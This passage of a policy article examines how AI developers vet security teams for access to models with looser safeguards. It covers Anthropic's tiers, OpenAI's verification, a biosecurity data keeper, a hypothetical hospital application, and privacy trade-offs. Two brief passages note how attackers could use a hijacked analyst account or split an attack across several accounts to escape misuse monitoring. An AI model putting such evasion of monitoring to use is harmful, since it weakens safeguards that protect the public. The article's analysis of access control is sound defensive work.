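| Records | Anthropic keeps data to look for misuse, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't exempt users from data retention |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Sometimes another attempt |

Neither programme offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. If an individual fails verification at OpenAI, support staff can't overturn the result or give details of the checks behind it, according to OpenAI's guidance. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user says they failed without explanation, heard from the help centre that it could do nothing, and switched to Claude.

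Users can also lose access because of the company's mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individuals affected. It apologized and called this its own error, but they had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### A biology paper with a separate keeper

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide who can use their own products, but biologists have tried letting someone else make such decisions. In October 2025 the journal Science published a paper, led by Microsoft researchers, about weaknesses in the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. The researchers had tested the software with AI protein-design tools, and its makers had strengthened it before publication. Journals normally expect authors to share their data and code so that others can verify the results, but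 some of the data and code for this paper might have helped people evade the checks.

The authors and the journal agreed to leave the sensitive material out of the paper and deposit it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization in Geneva. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The material is in several tiers according to how hazardous it is, so a scientist can ask for only what she needs.
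2. She tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants to do.
3. Biosecurity experts review the request.
4. If they approve it, she signs an agreement on how she may use the material, which can include a promise to keep it confidential.
5. IBBIS can release material more widely once it is no longer hazardous. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization is to take over.

Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for this. Unlike in the bird flu case, a keeper was in place when the paper came out.

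The main advantage is that a scientist who suspects the paper is wrong doesn't have to ask its authors for the evidence. IBBIS is not fully separate from them, because one of its staff co-wrote the paper and Microsoft paid for the scheme. Still, IBBIS has no product to sell to the people it turns down or to protect from their competition.

The arrangement relies heavily on checks before access because IBBIS can't see what a scientist does with a file on her own computer, whereas Anthropic can monitor how a customer uses Claude and cut her off. Once IBBIS approves a scientist, its power over her comes mostly from the agreement she signed. That may be enough for a few specialists whose careers depend on their reputations. It would be much riskier to share the weights of a powerful hacking model this way, because thousands of security teams might want them.

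### A small hospital applies

A three-person security team at an Ohio hospital might find suspicious software on a nurse's computer in early December 2026 and want Claude's help analyzing it.

Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code, sort security alerts and fix known flaws. But their safeguards may block them from analyzing malicious software, so a team that needs to do this work applies for Defense Access. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* lists regional hospitals among the organizations that qualify.

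An administrator submits one application for the whole hospital, with the hospital's registration details and her own identification. She explains that the hospital's team will analyse malicious software and check its own systems for flaws. The team has no professional certificates, but Anthropic doesn't ask for them in this tier.

The hospital must attest that staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use Claude) at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must also use sign-in methods that resist phishing and stop using long-lived keys. For three busy people, these security requirements may be the hardest part of the application.

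**Users.** If the hospital applied with an ordinary Team subscription, everyone on it, including the receptionists, would get the looser safeguards. The administrator therefore applies through Anthropic's developer platform, where she can limit access to the security team.

Anthropic aims to answer the hospital's application within two days. If it refuses, the hospital can keep using the general models and apply again after a week, preferably with better evidence.

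If Anthropic approves the application, the team can analyse the suspicious software. It has to be careful about what it uploads, because Anthropic keeps the data, and files from a nurse's computer may contain patients' records. If the team later wants to simulate a full attack on the hospital, it will probably not qualify for Red Team Access, but it can hire a testing firm that Anthropic has approved to work for customers. Only the firm's staff would use the model, and they would give the hospital a finished report.

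The application would probably stop a stranger who claimed to work at the hospital, but it might not stop the criminals who infected the nurse's computer. If they also got into a security analyst's computer while he was signed in, they could use Claude through his account, and their requests to analyse malicious software would look like a real hospital employee's normal work. Anthropic's monitoring might detect an attempt to build an attack, and its safeguards would probably block most of the work, as those safeguards did in the test of Defense Access.

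### Who gets left out

Vetting can exclude many honest people even when it works well. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of whom are malicious. The reviewers catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones. They would admit 10 malicious applicants and refuse 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the 585 people refused would be honest.

These mistakes affect independent researchers and small firms more than large companies. A large company can produce security certificates and assign someone to the application. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's red-team tier, however skilled they are, and to get Daybreak Blue they need a paid subscription and a physical security key. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a public credit needs at least two certified testers, so a one-person firm doesn't qualify.

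Foreign applicants face obstacles they can't remove. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In October Anthropic listed the legal environment as a factor in granting access, including the risk that an organization could be forced to hand over its access. This concern is reasonable for a company whose government might order it to help with spying, but it could also count against a children's hospital in the same country, which has no control over its government. For the Specialized tier, where the US government helps review every applicant, Anthropic said it was working with officials to admit more organizations in the United States and abroad.

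Exclusion also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage for security companies, alongside talent and data. Anthropic and OpenAI also have security products, Claude Security and Codex Security, so they may be deciding whether a competitor gets the tools it needs. A competitor that was refused access would have trouble finding out whether the refusal was justified.

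### Surveillance and revocable permission

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security professionals accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. The monitoring is useful because, without records, it is hard to notice a user who passed the checks and then misbehaved. But a security team's requests may describe unfixed flaws, and a thief who stole the records of many such teams would have a list of ways into their networks.

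Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data. Anthropic leaves ID images and selfies with Persona and doesn't copy them, but Anthropic's staff can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Someone who investigates a government's spyware may not want any company to hold both an image of her passport and a record of her work.

Vetted users also depend on access that others can withdraw. Anthropic may narrow or end it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Users can lose access even when they have done nothing wrong, as Glasswing's partners did in June when the government's order led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5.

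Even a clerical error can interrupt access. If an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit for Red Team users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. That could be serious during an attack. A hospital would be wise to keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, even if it is less capable.

### Clearer rules and a second opinion

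The easiest remedy is to publish the criteria, and Anthropic has done much of this. Its programme lists acceptable evidence for each kind of applicant, which is far more precise than the undefined "trusted users" in its safety framework. But the current rules omit the October version's list of general reasons for refusal, such as working mainly for military or police customers.

Applicants who are refused need to know which requirement they failed to meet. Companies worry, with some reason, that detailed explanations would teach impostors how to pass. But they could keep their fraud detection methods secret and still tell a hospital that its registration number didn't match or that its sign-in method was too weak.

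She also needs someone else to review the case. In the example above, suppose a second team with the same error rates reviewed all 585 refusals. It would admit about 470 of the 495 honest people, but also nine of the 90 malicious ones, raising the number of malicious users from 10 to 19. That might be worthwhile for Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most attacks, but not for Red Team Access. For that riskier tier, reviewers could insist on new evidence.

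### Accredited vetters

Developers could also let accredited organizations do some of the vetting. Anthropic already accepts membership in an international forum of incident-response teams, or accreditation from a testing body such as CREST, as evidence about a security firm. A hospital association could similarly vouch for its members. It would know which hospitals were real, and several AI companies could rely on one check. A vetter in Ghana could probably judge a Ghanaian hospital better than a company in San Francisco could.

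The vetters would need something at stake. An association that could lose its accreditation for approving impostors would have a reason to be careful, and regular checks on its refusals could keep it from being too strict. If there were several vetters, applicants might shop around for the most lenient one, as companies can with auditors, but a single vetter's mistakes would affect everybody.

Two of the proposals above lean toward an independent body. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent third party that brings together companies and public bodies might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. MAIAM would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access to them. The rationale it gives is that developers can act quickly but nobody verifies their decisions, while regulators have authority but act slowly.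 An independent body would improve accountability most if it could also overturn a developer's refusal to grant access.

### Help without handing over the model

Some defenders don't need access to the models themselves. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models. It also started a programme that sends engineers to the people who protect power, water and transport systems. A volunteer who maintains a small but important program can get a list of its flaws without passing the identity check required to use a hacking model. Such services suit organizations with few staff, but the AI developer chooses whom to help and for how long.

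### Access that respects privacy

Where users do need the model, developers can limit how much they learn about those users. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep their data in cloud storage they control, while Anthropic continues to check for misuse. Some organizations are already exempt from data retention. An accredited vetter could confirm that an individual is a qualified researcher without telling the developer her name. The vetter would reveal her name only if there were strong evidence of misuse, and preferably only after an independent person had agreed.

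Storing each account's records separately and hiding the names protects honest users, but it makes some attacks harder to detect. The developer might miss that five accounts are each working on a different part of the same attack, which it might have noticed if it could see all its users' requests. The strictest privacy protections therefore fit Defense Access better than Red Team Access, where the safeguards stop much less and the records matter more.
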